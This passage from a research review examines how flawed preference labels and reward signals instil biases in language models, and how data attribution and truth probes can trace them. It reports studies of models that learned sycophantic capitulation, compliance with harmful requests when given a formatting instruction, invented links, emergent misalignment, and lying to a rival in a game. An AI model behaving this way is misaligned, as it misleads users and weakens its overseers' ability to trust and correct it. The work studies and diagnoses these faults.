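The researchers compared the reward models' rankings with those from a website where visitors choose between pairs of things and people named in Wikipedia. The site had collected 1.8 million choices from 12,515 visitors. The visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd out of more than 7,300 items, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The visitors are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models did not, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

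Christian and colleagues suggest that the names of these groups appear mostly in the rejected responses in safety data, because those responses are often hateful. If so, every label could be correct, since raters are right to reject hateful responses, but the reward model would have wrongly learned to penalise the groups' names along with the hatred. The dislike of sustainability in Community Alignment could cause the same kind of error in a reward model. The researchers did not check their explanation against the training data, which is poorly documented for most of these models.

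The method is exhaustive only for single-token answers, which are unlike the responses reward models usually score. It could not detect a preference for hedging or invented quotations, although the researchers also used an approximate search to find longer answers with extreme scores.

### Did the bias come from the labels?

Testing a finished reward model shows that it has a bias, but not whether raters' mistakes caused it. Testing the model before and after it trains on a particular dataset can help narrow down the cause. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) compared two reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. Both had trained on the same three datasets, but only one had also trained on Anthropic-HH.

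GPT-4 Turbo marked each response in Anthropic-HH for 19 features, including harmlessness and eloquence. The researchers then fitted the regression

$$r = \alpha + \sum_k \beta_k f_k + \text{error},$$

where $\alpha$ is a baseline for the prompt, and $f_k$ is 1 if the response has feature $k$ and 0 otherwise. They call $\beta_k$ the feature's imprint, the number of points it adds when the other features stay the same. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the model that had not seen Anthropic-HH and 2.09 in the one that had. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Someone who tested only the later model might have blamed Anthropic-HH for its preference for eloquent answers, but that preference was already there and training on these labels weakened it.

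Revel and colleagues also counted how often the later model disagreed with the labels it had trained on, which they call alignment resistance. The later model scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs. In 8% of all pairs, the earlier model had agreed with the label and the later one did not. GPT-4 Turbo rated the two responses differently on helpfulness or harmlessness in only 27% of pairs. In those pairs, it agreed with the human label 86% of the time when both reward models also agreed with the label, and 34% of the time when both disagreed with it. Many of the resisted labels may therefore be mistakes, although the reward models and GPT-4 Turbo could also make the same errors.

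Resistance, like ranking labels by loss, misses the mistakes that a reward model has learned from its labels. The imprints are more useful for finding these mistakes, since a large imprint for confidence would be visible even if the model agreed closely with its labels.

Some biases come from the language model a reward model is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same preference pairs with the same settings. The Llama versions gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma versions to words about relationships, such as "family". The labels cannot explain this difference because they were identical. The original language models already differed in the same way in how likely they were to produce these words.

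The gap was widest early in training and narrowed with more data. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 pairs in these experiments. Two reward models from another group still differed after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method was designed to preserve more of the original model.

Training might also exaggerate a mild preference in the labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested for this in reward models trained on a public preference dataset from Skywork. When only one response in a training pair used a list or similar formatting, that response was labelled the better one 65.5% of the time. In tests where formatting was the main difference, preference models chose the formatted response 89.5% of the time.

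These two percentages do not prove that training exaggerated the mild preference. A reward model that had learned the preference exactly would give formatting a small bonus, and that bonus would decide every pair that differed only in formatting. The size of the score gap is better evidence. By that measure, the reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested for hedging did seem to exaggerate the mild preference in its labels.

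The study's results for jargon point to a different cause. Training labels favoured the response with jargon 54.4% of the time, but new raters liked jargon less when the researchers added it without changing much else. The original raters may have preferred something that often accompanies jargon, such as expertise, and the reward model may have learned to reward the jargon itself. Across all five features, the average correlation was +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with the new raters' choices. The opposite signs suggest that the reward model learned something other than what people wanted. But the new raters were not the original raters, so some of the difference may come from the two groups having different preferences.

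### When a correction creates a new bias

Attempts to remove one bias can produce another that was in nobody's labels. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model using Skywork-V2-8B and subtracted points for length:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}.$$

With $\lambda$ set to 4 or 8, responses became shorter, as intended. They also became more confident, and the model's accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended general-knowledge questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. One plausible reason is that caveats add length. At $\lambda = 4$, a 20-token caveat adds 0.8 points to the penalty, so removing it increases the total reward unless the reward model's score falls by more than 0.8 points.

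Testing the corrected reward on a fixed set of responses may not show whether the correction removed the problem or shifted it to another feature. Lamparth and colleagues prove that both outcomes can produce exactly the same results on such a set, even if the true quality of every response is known. This is because training leads the language model to write new kinds of response, and the fixed set contains no evidence about those. They reviewed 30 published attempts to correct biases and found that none reported enough to establish success. They recommend also measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the responses that a language model writes after training on the corrected reward.

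Searching a reward model alone can reveal a bias, but it may not show whether a language model trained on its scores will learn to exploit that bias. Skywork-V2-8B gives higher scores to text with triple spaces, but a language model that almost never writes them may never be rewarded for them during training.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

A language model in a widely used product learned a habit from an odd bonus in its training reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company noticed because users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in a check of the model's verbal habits.

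The increase did not seem alarming until a later model, GPT-5.4, mentioned goblins even more often. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. ChatGPT therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response with this personality as without it.

OpenAI then compared responses to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, a reward signal it had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the responses with creature words. The automated search makes a similar comparison, but here the investigators already knew which attribute to test. A search by pairs might well have missed this attribute, because a judge has little reason to object to a single mention of a goblin.

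The reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was on, but mentions grew by nearly the same proportion when it was off. Later training could then spread the habit further, because developers reuse a model's outputs as examples for it or its successors to imitate. A search of the examples used to train GPT-5.5 in this way found many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

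OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company added an instruction against the habit to its coding tool.

The goblin habit came from a reward signal, and OpenAI does not show that human labels were behind it, so the incident is not evidence that raters liked goblins. It also shows how hard it can be to separate a bias that training created from one that a model inherited from its data. By the time GPT-5.5 was trained, the habit that the reward had created in earlier models was also in the training examples. An auditor who saw only those examples could have mistaken it for the preference of whoever had chosen them.

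## Can a bad behaviour be traced to the labels that taught it?

OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward signal. Tracing a behaviour to particular labels is harder, because a preference dataset may hold hundreds of thousands of them. The direct test is to remove a label, train again and see whether the behaviour changes, but doing this for every label takes too much compute. Data attribution methods instead estimate which examples contributed most to a behaviour. Researchers can then check the estimate by removing the top-ranked examples at once and retraining.

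### A safeguard that preference training weakened

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri tried this on a fault that nobody had planted. (Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.) They examined OLMo 2 7B, an open language model whose developers released versions from before and after DPO. Both versions refused certain harmful requests. When the researchers added a formatting instruction, such as a word limit, the earlier version still refused but the later one often complied. For one request, adding a word limit raised the later version's compliance rate from 0% to 95%.

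Their method describes the behaviour and each preference pair as directions in the earlier model's activations. Let $a(x,y)$ be the average of the activations over the tokens of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The behaviour's direction is

$$v = \text{average over prompts of } \big[a(x, y_{\text{after}}) - a(x, y_{\text{before}})\big],$$

where $y_{\text{after}}$ is the later model's harmful response and $y_{\text{before}}$ the earlier model's refusal. Each preference pair gets a direction of its own,

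$$d_i = a(x_i, \text{chosen}) - a(x_i, \text{rejected}).$$

The pair's score is the cosine similarity of $v$ and $d_i$, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Xiao and Aranguri computed $v$ from 150 prompts, chosen from 8,000 because they produced a harmful response only after DPO and only with the formatting instruction. Adding $v$ to the earlier model's activations made it comply with harmful requests, but only when the instruction was present. This is good evidence that $v$ represents this particular fault and not compliance in general.

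The similarity, like an influence score, measures which way a label pushes the model, but not whether the label is wrong. In the highest-ranked pairs, the prompts were requests for crude, explicit or mocking material, and the label favoured a response that complied over one that refused. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the label favoured a refusal. Some of the requests in these pairs were similar to the top-ranked ones, while others were harmless, such as one for a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme. The labels were therefore inconsistent about when to refuse, and some probably taught the model to refuse too much.

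Xiao and Aranguri then changed the dataset of 378,000 pairs in three ways and repeated DPO after each.

| Change to the dataset | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Switch the labels of those 30,000 pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with a response from four source models | 84% |

Switching a pair's label reduces the behaviour more than removing the pair does, because the switched pair trains the model against the behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri take the larger reduction as a sign that the pairs were mislabelled, but switching correct labels would also weaken any behaviour they had encouraged. The content of the pairs is better evidence of mislabelling. Switching also slightly lowered the model's score on a mathematics test, and both switching and removal made it refuse harmless requests slightly more often.

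The third change is the most effective but the least selective. Twenty language models had written the responses, and the researchers dropped the four whose winning responses appeared most often near the top of the ranking. If all 20 had contributed equally, this would remove about 37% of the dataset, whereas the 30,000 pairs make up 8%.

Xiao and Aranguri also ranked the pairs in two other ways. One used GPT-5-mini to rate the toxicity of each response, and ranked pairs by how much more toxic the winner was than the loser. The other compared each pair's training gradient with the gradients from 150 examples of the behaviour. Both did better than the activation method when the researchers removed the fewest pairs, but the activation method did best at 30,000 pairs, both for removing and for switching. It was also cheaper. Once they had computed $v$, it cost about $30 for the whole dataset,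 compared with $320 for the gradients and $500 for GPT-5-mini.

GPT-4o made these labels, not human raters. It graded several responses to each prompt. The response with the highest grade won, and the losing response was chosen at random from the rest. The systematic error here is therefore an AI judge's. The method should also work on human labels, since it uses only the pairs and the model, and Arena's voters had a similar preference for unsafe answers.

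The method needs a known behaviour to start from. Xiao and Aranguri also tried a version without one. They compared the change in the model's responses to ordinary prompts with random training pairs, and grouped those that matched. One group contained harmful requests that only the later model complied with, along with training pairs that rewarded compliance. They do not claim that this version would have revealed the role of formatting instructions, which they had first noticed by reading users' prompts.

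### Predicting what the labels will teach

A developer would rather know about such a fault before training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a preference dataset which behaviours DPO would strengthen. They used Dolci, a dataset of about 260,000 pairs used to train the OLMo 3 models. Most of its labels come from a simple rule or an AI judge.

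They ran both responses in each pair through a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had not yet had preference training, and used a sparse autoencoder to turn the activations into features. Single features can be too specific, so they grouped features that tend to be active together. They also grouped the pairs by which features appeared in either response, ignoring which response had won. For each group of pairs $B$ and group of features $R$, they computed

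$$\Delta = \text{average of } u \text{ inside } B \;-\; \text{average of } u \text{ outside } B,$$

where $u$ measures how much more often the features in $R$ appear in the chosen response than in the rejected one. Subtracting the average outside $B$ matters because winning responses may be longer throughout the dataset and so contain more of everything. The researchers kept only the combinations for which $\Delta$ had the same sign in both halves of the data.

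They then trained the model with DPO and compared its responses before and after training. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed (an $R^2$ of 0.9). A second version, which grouped pairs by the content of the prompt to find habits that appear only in certain contexts, reached an $R^2$ of 0.58. Many of its groups held around 0.1% of the data, or about 260 pairs.

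The 0.9 figure is impressive, but the test prompts came from Dolci itself. DPO trains a model to favour the chosen responses to those prompts, so its new responses ought to contain more of the features found in the chosen ones. The test shows that the method accurately measures what the dataset teaches overall. It is weaker evidence about how the model will behave on requests unlike those in the dataset.

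The method found some faults that ordinary tests confirmed. It identified pairs that reward compliance with unsafe requests, many of them presented as fiction, and DPO on Dolci made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Other faults appeared only in narrow contexts. Standard tests showed little change in sycophancy, but the trained model had begun to praise users who asked nonsensical physics questions. It also gave more links in answers about sensitive topics, and almost all the links were invented. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, an article about the same research, also describes a group of pairs that nobody would have written a test for, which rewarded stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and the fish die of the smell.

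### Four ways to block a lesson

Once a developer has found an unwanted concept, Bhalla and colleagues describe four ways to keep the model from learning it:

- Data filtering removes the examples, or the individual words, that express the concept.
- Reward shaping subtracts the concept's strength $s$ from the reward, $r_{\text{new}} = r - \lambda s$, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction.
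- Activation steering adds the concept's direction to the activations during training, so that the model can fit the labels without learning to produce the concept itself.
- Inoculation prompting asks for the concept in the training prompt, so that the model links it to the request. The developer leaves the request out when people use the model.

In the Vanuatu example, raters gave a bonus of 1.5 points for a confident tone. If $s$ is 1 for a confident answer and 0 for a hedged one, setting $\lambda$ to 1.5 cancels the bonus and leaves the points for correctness. The developer must measure tone without also measuring something useful, and choose $\lambda$ well. Lamparth and colleagues used the same kind of correction for length, and their model became more confident and less accurate.

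Bhalla and colleagues first tested the four methods on traits they had planted in 5% of the prompts, including overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins. The model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses to one set of test questions. All four methods could reduce the planted traits substantially, but removing individual words worked less well for broad traits than for goblins.

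Results on Dolci's own faults were more mixed. Reward shaping was the most reliable way to restore refusals of harmful requests, across models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and it kept much of the accuracy that DPO had added. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement. Attempts to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold type, usually reduced other kinds too. Even the best method only partly reduced the faults confined to a narrow context, and the reduction was statistically reliable only for the invented links. Removing the pairs with questionable fan fiction did not stop the model from learning to write more of it. The researchers found a much larger group of similar examples in the data from the earlier training stage.

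This work is hard to classify as either repair before training or inspection after it, because the network that Bhalla and colleagues inspect has not yet learned from the labels in question. Movva and colleagues also listed the patterns in a dataset before training on it. The new step is to train the model and check the list against what it learned.

### Attribution to a concept

When influence functions measure effects on the loss for a single test example, the training examples they rank highest often share little with it except words. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the test loss with the strength of a concept, such as the output of a probe for malicious behaviour. It also shows that dropping the parts of the calculation that take the most computation leaves something close to a simple rule, which ranks examples by how far their activations lie along the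 concept's direction. For 1,000 examples, the full method took 1,170 seconds and the simple rule took 57.

They tested both on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as wrong medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Half of each training set was harmless and half bad. Removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest reduced the bad behaviour more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. The simple rule was competitive when the training examples resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed when they did not, as with mistakes in school mathematics.

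Training on all of OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by people, raised a model's harmfulness score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. When the model was trained on only the 5% of the data that the simple rule ranked safest, it followed instructions equally well and its harmfulness score was 0.8. The lower score may come partly from using less data, because harmfulness rose with the amount of training.

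### When targeted removal does no better than chance

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) notes that real datasets do not come with a record of which examples caused which behaviours, so most tests of attribution plant the bad examples. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee instead tried several methods on habits that a model had picked up in ordinary training. They took a version of OLMo 3 7B from before its chatbot training and trained it to imitate 25,000 example conversations, a 1% sample of the developers' own data. They did not use preference pairs.

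They picked seven behaviours: using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning politically liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing potentially harmful requests. They ranked the conversations with a probe, an AI judge, a gradient method, and activation methods adapted from Goodfire's. Then they removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained, and compared the result with that of removing the same number at random.

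For every behaviour except refusal, targeted removal generally did no better than random removal. One probe seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but the model trained on the remaining data had apparently failed to become a chatbot. Only about 0.2% of the conversations contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model say it less. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the share of answers with bold type.

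A control experiment suggests that the methods themselves were sound. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations and used each method to choose 6,000 of the 12,000 to remove. They then retrained the model and measured how often it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

| How they chose the 6,000 to remove | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers |
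|---|---|---|
| None removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Gradient method | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| AI judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the failure on ordinary habits. The training data may teach each habit through a very large number of examples that each contribute a little. Or the model may already have had the habits as part of a chatbot persona, and any training that makes it act as a chatbot brings them out.

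Training only on coding problems, or only on reasoning problems, brought out all the behaviours except refusal, though some were weaker. This fits both explanations. In a more telling test, which involved no training, Rosser and Lee began the untrained model's response with "Okay,". Its behaviour moved towards the trained model's, and for some habits fully matched it, but refusal did not increase. The earlier stage of training had included many examples of reasoning and instruction-following, which could have supplied the persona. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from a version without that stage.

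In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) similarly found that training on bad examples strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation. They searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text that activates the most important features, and found stories about villains and domination. They did not retrain the model without those documents, so the link to pretraining is a correlation.

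The negative result is not conclusive, because the quick training produced a usable chatbot answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the released OLMo 3, and seven behaviours are a small sample. Still, the finding that refusal could be filtered out fits the OLMo 2 case, where the fault was a failure to refuse.

### Concentrated and diffuse causes

The simplest explanation for these results is that filtering works when a small part of the data causes the behaviour and fails when the cause is spread throughout. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this with real preference data in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked OLMo 3 7B questions that it answered correctly, then had the user object. The model switched to a wrong answer about 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after. They ranked the preference pairs with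 Xiao and Aranguri's method and removed up to 60,000 of them, 23% of the dataset, with little effect.

The pairs contained no visible examples of the behaviour. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that response won just 10.6% of the time, so anyone who read the data would have expected it to discourage sycophancy. The cause lay in how the developers had built the pairs. In about half the dataset, a response from a large model, Qwen3-32B, automatically beat one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to an objection. If model $C$ writes every winning response and model $R$ every losing one, the reward that best explains the labels is

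$$r(y) = \ln \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)},$$

where $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ are the probabilities that each model would write $y$. DPO then trains the new model to resemble $C$ and differ from $R$ in every respect, including habits that the pairs never display.

Blank and colleagues confirmed this by reversing the labels in that half of the data. The model gave in 35% of the time when trained on the original labels and 0.6% of the time when trained on the reversed ones. Across 15 models trained with different pairs of teachers, the ratio between the teachers' rates of giving in predicted the trained model's rate well ($R^2$ of 0.76). About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs from the dataset were enough to produce the full effect, so discarding 70% of the dataset at random would not weaken the effect.

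All of those labels could be correct, since the large model's responses are usually better. Human labels could have the same effect if raters often prefer the responses of a more capable model that is also more sycophantic. A record of which model wrote each response would reveal the problem, but checking individual labels would not. Removing data by source model was also the most effective approach in the OLMo 2 case.

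| Behaviour | Share of data removed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests that specify a format (Xiao and Aranguri) | 8% | Fell by 63% |
| Refusing (Rosser and Lee) | 10% or 25% | Fell more than with random removal |
| Six other chatbot habits (Rosser and Lee) | 10% or 25% | Mostly no better than random removal |
| Giving in to objections (Blank and colleagues) | Up to 23% | Little change |

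Concentration explains most of this pattern, but not the habit of saying "your feelings are valid". Very few of the conversations contained the phrase, yet the methods could not remove the habit. It seems more plausible that the model already had a habit like this, in which case no example in the dataset caused it.

Another obstacle is that many examples can teach the same behaviour. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. Removing the most influential 20% of examples lowered this to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. The ranking was informative, but a random 5% of the examples, fewer than 300, produced the full effect. When any few hundred examples can teach a behaviour, removing the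 worst ones helps little unless almost all the bad examples are removed or harmless data dilutes the rest. In Rosser and Lee's mixture, the misaligned answers nearly disappeared even though the probe left more than 1,400 bad examples among 6,000.

A single direction in the activations may represent a shared preference for a confident tone, which would make the preference easy to find. But its effect would probably be spread across every pair in which the answers differ in tone. In the geographer's dataset, 88% of the labels favour the confident answer. Removing the 8% of pairs that score highest for confidence would lower that share only to 87%, and switching their labels would lower it to 80%. Correcting the reward for tone looks more promising than filtering, because it acts on all the pairs at once.

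### When the model writes its own training data

All these methods assume a fixed dataset. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses throughout training, a reward model or a program scores them, and the scores determine the next update. These responses can't be cleaned before training, and each one depends on what the model had learned when it wrote it.

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested whether gradient methods can trace a behaviour to the responses (or rollouts) that taught it. The experiment taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model the habit of answering "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", both made-up words. Ten examples introduced the association. During the first 200 of 1,000 training steps, a random half of the responses could earn a large bonus for containing "QZXBT". In an earlier, closely matched experiment, removing the responses that had earned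 the bonus and retraining reduced the habit by 15 to 35 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of random responses had no effect, so the habit had a cause that a good method could find.

At first the gradient methods seemed to find it. The table shows what share of the top-ranked responses had earned the bonus.

| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the planted habit | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
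| Size of the gradient alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

Ranking by the size of the gradient makes no reference to the habit, yet it did about as well. The reason lies in the training algorithm, GRPO, which has the model write several responses to each prompt and gives each one an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

If all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The bonus created differences in reward, so large gradients marked the steps where the model learned. Within those steps, no method did meaningfully better than chance, and none could have, because Nautiyal recorded only one gradient per step, which all the responses in that step shared.

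Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each of a new set of responses. By then the model used the planted word most of the time, so a response without it was unusual for the model. Measuring how probable the model found each response identified the planted word at least as well as the gradient methods did. After a correction for this probability, the gradient method's AUC (0.5 is guessing) was 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three runs, so a study with a single run could have reported either success or failure. On a fresh set of responses from the second run's model, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is not reliably better than guessing.

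In all three runs, the gradient from the planted word alone pointed in the same general direction as the gradient for the habit. Attribution to short passages may therefore work better than attribution to whole responses. But a single made-up word is an easy test case, and the result may not hold for larger models or for habits that affect a whole response, such as sycophancy.

Even a reliable method would trace the behaviour only as far as the responses that earned high rewards. In this experiment, a program gave the bonus. If a reward model had given it, a developer would still have to find the human labels that taught the reward model to do so.

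## Does a model trained on wrong labels still represent the right answer?

Data attribution starts from a behaviour that someone has noticed. Developers could instead start from facts the model already represents. A language model has probably learned that Port Vila is the capital of Vanuatu long before it trains on raters' choices. If training on those choices changes the model's answers but leaves the fact represented in its activations, a probe for truth would score Port Vila above Luganville, even in a pair where the rater chose Luganville. Developers could collect such disagreements and check those labels first, without having to suspect tone or any other cause of error.

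### Two ways to fit the same labels

In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center called the underlying problem "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). The aim is to find patterns in a model's activations that track the truth even when nobody can trust its output or check the answer.

Suppose a developer trains a second program, a reporter, to answer questions by reading the model's activations, and people supply the training answers. The reporter could learn to report what the model represents as true, or it could learn to predict what a person would believe. The two kinds of reporter give different answers only where people are wrong, which is where the developer needs the reporter most. If some of the training answers are mistaken, the reporter that predicts human belief fits them better.

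### Searching for truth without labels

An early attempt to avoid human answers altogether was contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The method takes a yes-or-no question, writes it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and records the model's activations for each. It subtracts the average activations of each group, so that a probe can't succeed just by recognising the word "Yes". It then looks for a linear probe that gives the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true with the smallest average loss

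$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01. The loss is the same if the probe swaps true and false, so someone must determine separately which output means true.

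Across five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions in the prompt to mislead the models. This had little effect on most models, but one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

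However, many properties besides truth satisfy the loss. Suppose the question is whether the first response in a preference pair is better. A probe that outputs yes whenever the first response sounds more confident, and no otherwise, is perfectly consistent and decisive. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this kind of failure in 2023, when CCS found a probe for whether an answer agreed with a character in the prompt.

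Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found that newer methods have the same problem. They gave a model correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems and added a remark that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points and a change of tense by less than two, presumably because the model represents those properties less prominently. When the task was to judge whether political statements were accurate, nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. These methods included a probe trained on correct labels for an easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers.

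*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a later label-free method. It looks for a set of labels that are logically consistent and easy to predict from one another, according to the model. The method did no better than guessing when the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The task was impossible by design, but the result confirms that such methods recover whatever distinction is prominent in the model, and a confident tone is likely to be prominent. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures may also go unnoticed, because developers would use these methods where they have no correct labels to test against.

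### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) planted errors in the training labels so that they could check a probe's answers. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of true-or-false questions. The labels were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a wrong rule when it contained "Bob". In arithmetic, for example, the Bob rule labels a sum true only if its first digit is one too high, so 34 + 51 = 85 is labeled false and 34 + 51 = 95 is labeled true. In a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, the Bob label depends only on whether words such as "not" and "never" appear.

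Mallen and colleagues then trained probes on prompts with Alice's name and tested them on prompts with Bob's. A probe could do well in training by detecting either the correct answer or the answer the model was about to give, since the two always matched for Alice. Probes in the middle layers usually still gave the correct answer for Bob, but probes in later layers sometimes gave Bob's answer. The researchers therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well on Alice's questions as at any layer, a rule that requires no knowledge of Bob's errors.

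They measured success by the share of a performance gap that a probe recovered:

$$\frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

The floor, the ceiling and each method's score are AUCs. The floor comes from a probe trained to give Bob's answers, and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers to Alice's questions. When probes were trained on Alice's questions and tested on Bob's, the best method recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. The floor was 0.53, the ceiling was 0.87 and the best method scored 0.79.

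| Probe | Share of the gap recovered on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on "true" and "false" versions, Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| Difference between average activations, Alice's easy questions | 69% |
| CCS, Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS, all of Alice's and Bob's questions | 15% |

The best method's result ranged from 40% on science questions to 92% on whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, excluding two subjects where the gap was too small to measure reliably. The last row of the table matters most for flawed feedback. CCS performed much worse when the doubtful data was included, which is a problem for developers who want to apply it directly to that data because it needs almost no labels.

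### A probe need not be more accurate than the raters

Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than people or the model's output, as long as it makes different errors. The geographer's dataset, in which 66% of labels are correct, shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer flags every pair where the probe disagrees with the label. The first two rows of the table assume that the probe's errors are independent of the raters'.

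| Probe | Probe's accuracy | Labels flagged | Flagged labels that are wrong | Share of all wrong labels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows most capitals | 90% | 37% | 82% | 90% |
| As accurate as the labels | 66% | 45% | 50% | 66% |
| Follows tone | 60% | 12% | 25% | 9% |

The probe in the second row is no more accurate than the labels, but it still finds two-thirds of the mistakes. The probe that follows tone is only slightly less accurate, but most of the labels it flags are correct, as with confident learning. Real probes will fall between these cases. An obscure capital is hard for raters and probably for the model too, so both will make some of the same errors even if the probe ignores tone.

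### What truth probes actually detect

A probe that does well on clean examples can still measure the wrong thing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) used a game in which a model is shown a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In the main experiment, rewards had trained the model to lie to the rival every time. A probe trained on the model's last layer in conversations with the ally had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival, meaning it ranked the answers almost perfectly in reverse. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1, so the secret bit could still be read from the model.

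The ally's conversations can't show whether a probe detects the truth or the answer the task calls for. In another model, two probes scored perfectly on conversations with the ally but 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with the rival. Training on both kinds of conversation solves this, but it requires correct labels for the conversations in which the model lies. For preference data, the equivalent is a set of checked pairs that raters tend to get wrong. Jayabahu also notes that the prompt stated the secret bit, so the probe may have been picking it up from there. When a model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, a probe could still recover it, but only in deeper layers.

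The choice of layer affects other tests too. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts classified similar facts almost perfectly from the fourth layer onwards, but they classified negated facts backwards up to about the tenth layer. They handled both only in the middle layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports more encouraging results, with reasonable generalisation from limited supervision.

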